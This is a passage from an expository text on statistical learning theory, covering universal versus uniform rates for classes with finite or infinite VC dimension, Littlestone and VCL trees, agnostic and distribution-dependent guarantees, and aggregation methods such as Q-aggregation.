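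In a harder version of the game, the opponent names one point, then two, then three, and so on, and every combination of labels for each group must be possible. If the opponent can continue forever, the class has an infinite VCL tree and its best rate is arbitrarily slow. If V is finite, the game stops once a group has more than V points.

Some classes of infinite VC dimension have no infinite tree of either kind. One example is the set of all classifiers on pairs of whole numbers whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when a coordinate increases. For every k, the points (0, k), (1, k − 1), …, (k, 0) can have any labels, because none of them is at least as large as another in both coordinates. V is therefore infinite and no uniform guarantee exists, but for each fixed distribution the best excess risk falls almost exponentially.

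| Class | Example | Best uniform rate | ERM, fixed distribution | Best learner, fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three classifiers | N = 1,000 | 1/√n | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, V finite, no infinite Littlestone tree | thresholds on whole numbers | 1/√n | o(1/√n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Infinite, V finite, infinite Littlestone tree | thresholds on the real line | 1/√n | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |
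| V infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | monotone classifiers on pairs of whole numbers | none | arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) |
| Infinite VCL tree | finite unions of intervals | none | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

This kind of learning is easier when the Bayes classifier g* lies outside the class, even though that condition ruled out uniform fast rates for most classes. Hanneke and Moran's learner includes a method whose risk approaches L(g*) for every distribution. If g* is better than every classifier in the class, the method's risk eventually drops below L(g°), and its excess risk becomes negative. This may take many examples. In the earlier example with ten billion cells and two constant classifiers whose risks differ by 1 point, a learner that records labels is sure to beat the better constant only after about 200 million examples.

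### Which constants may depend on the distribution

The exponential rate for finite classes requires constants that depend on how the labels arise, not only on the features. Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, study guarantees that must hold for every way of labelling, with constants that may depend on the distribution of X. Their example is an email provider that has a fixed archive of messages but doesn't yet know whether the task will be to detect spam, phishing or urgent messages. With this requirement, two classifiers are enough to force the rate 1/√n, as in the two-coin problem, where the features play no role.

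Fast rates are possible again if the learner only has to come within a factor 1 + λ of the best risk in the class. Finite classes then have an exponential rate, and infinite classes of finite VC dimension have the rate 1/n. In the two-coin problem with λ = 0.1, the wrong answer is within the allowed factor unless ε exceeds about 0.048. For such a coin, the majority vote at n = 10,000 is wrong with probability at most about one in a million.

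For a finite class of classifiers, ERM has both the best uniform rate and the best universal rate. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that it doesn't have both for squared error. The best uniform rate is then log N/n. ERM gets only √(log N/n) because it outputs a single predictor, while a mixture has a lower squared error than a random choice among its members. But many methods that mix predictors don't achieve the exponential universal rate. Sequential averaging, for example, gives some weight to predictors chosen after only a few examples, and that weight shrinks no faster than 1/n.

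Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation, a known method, achieves both rates for finite classes. It sets the mixture's weights by scoring both the whole mixture and its individual members. For countably infinite classes, they prove that a method can get closer to one rate only by moving further from the other.
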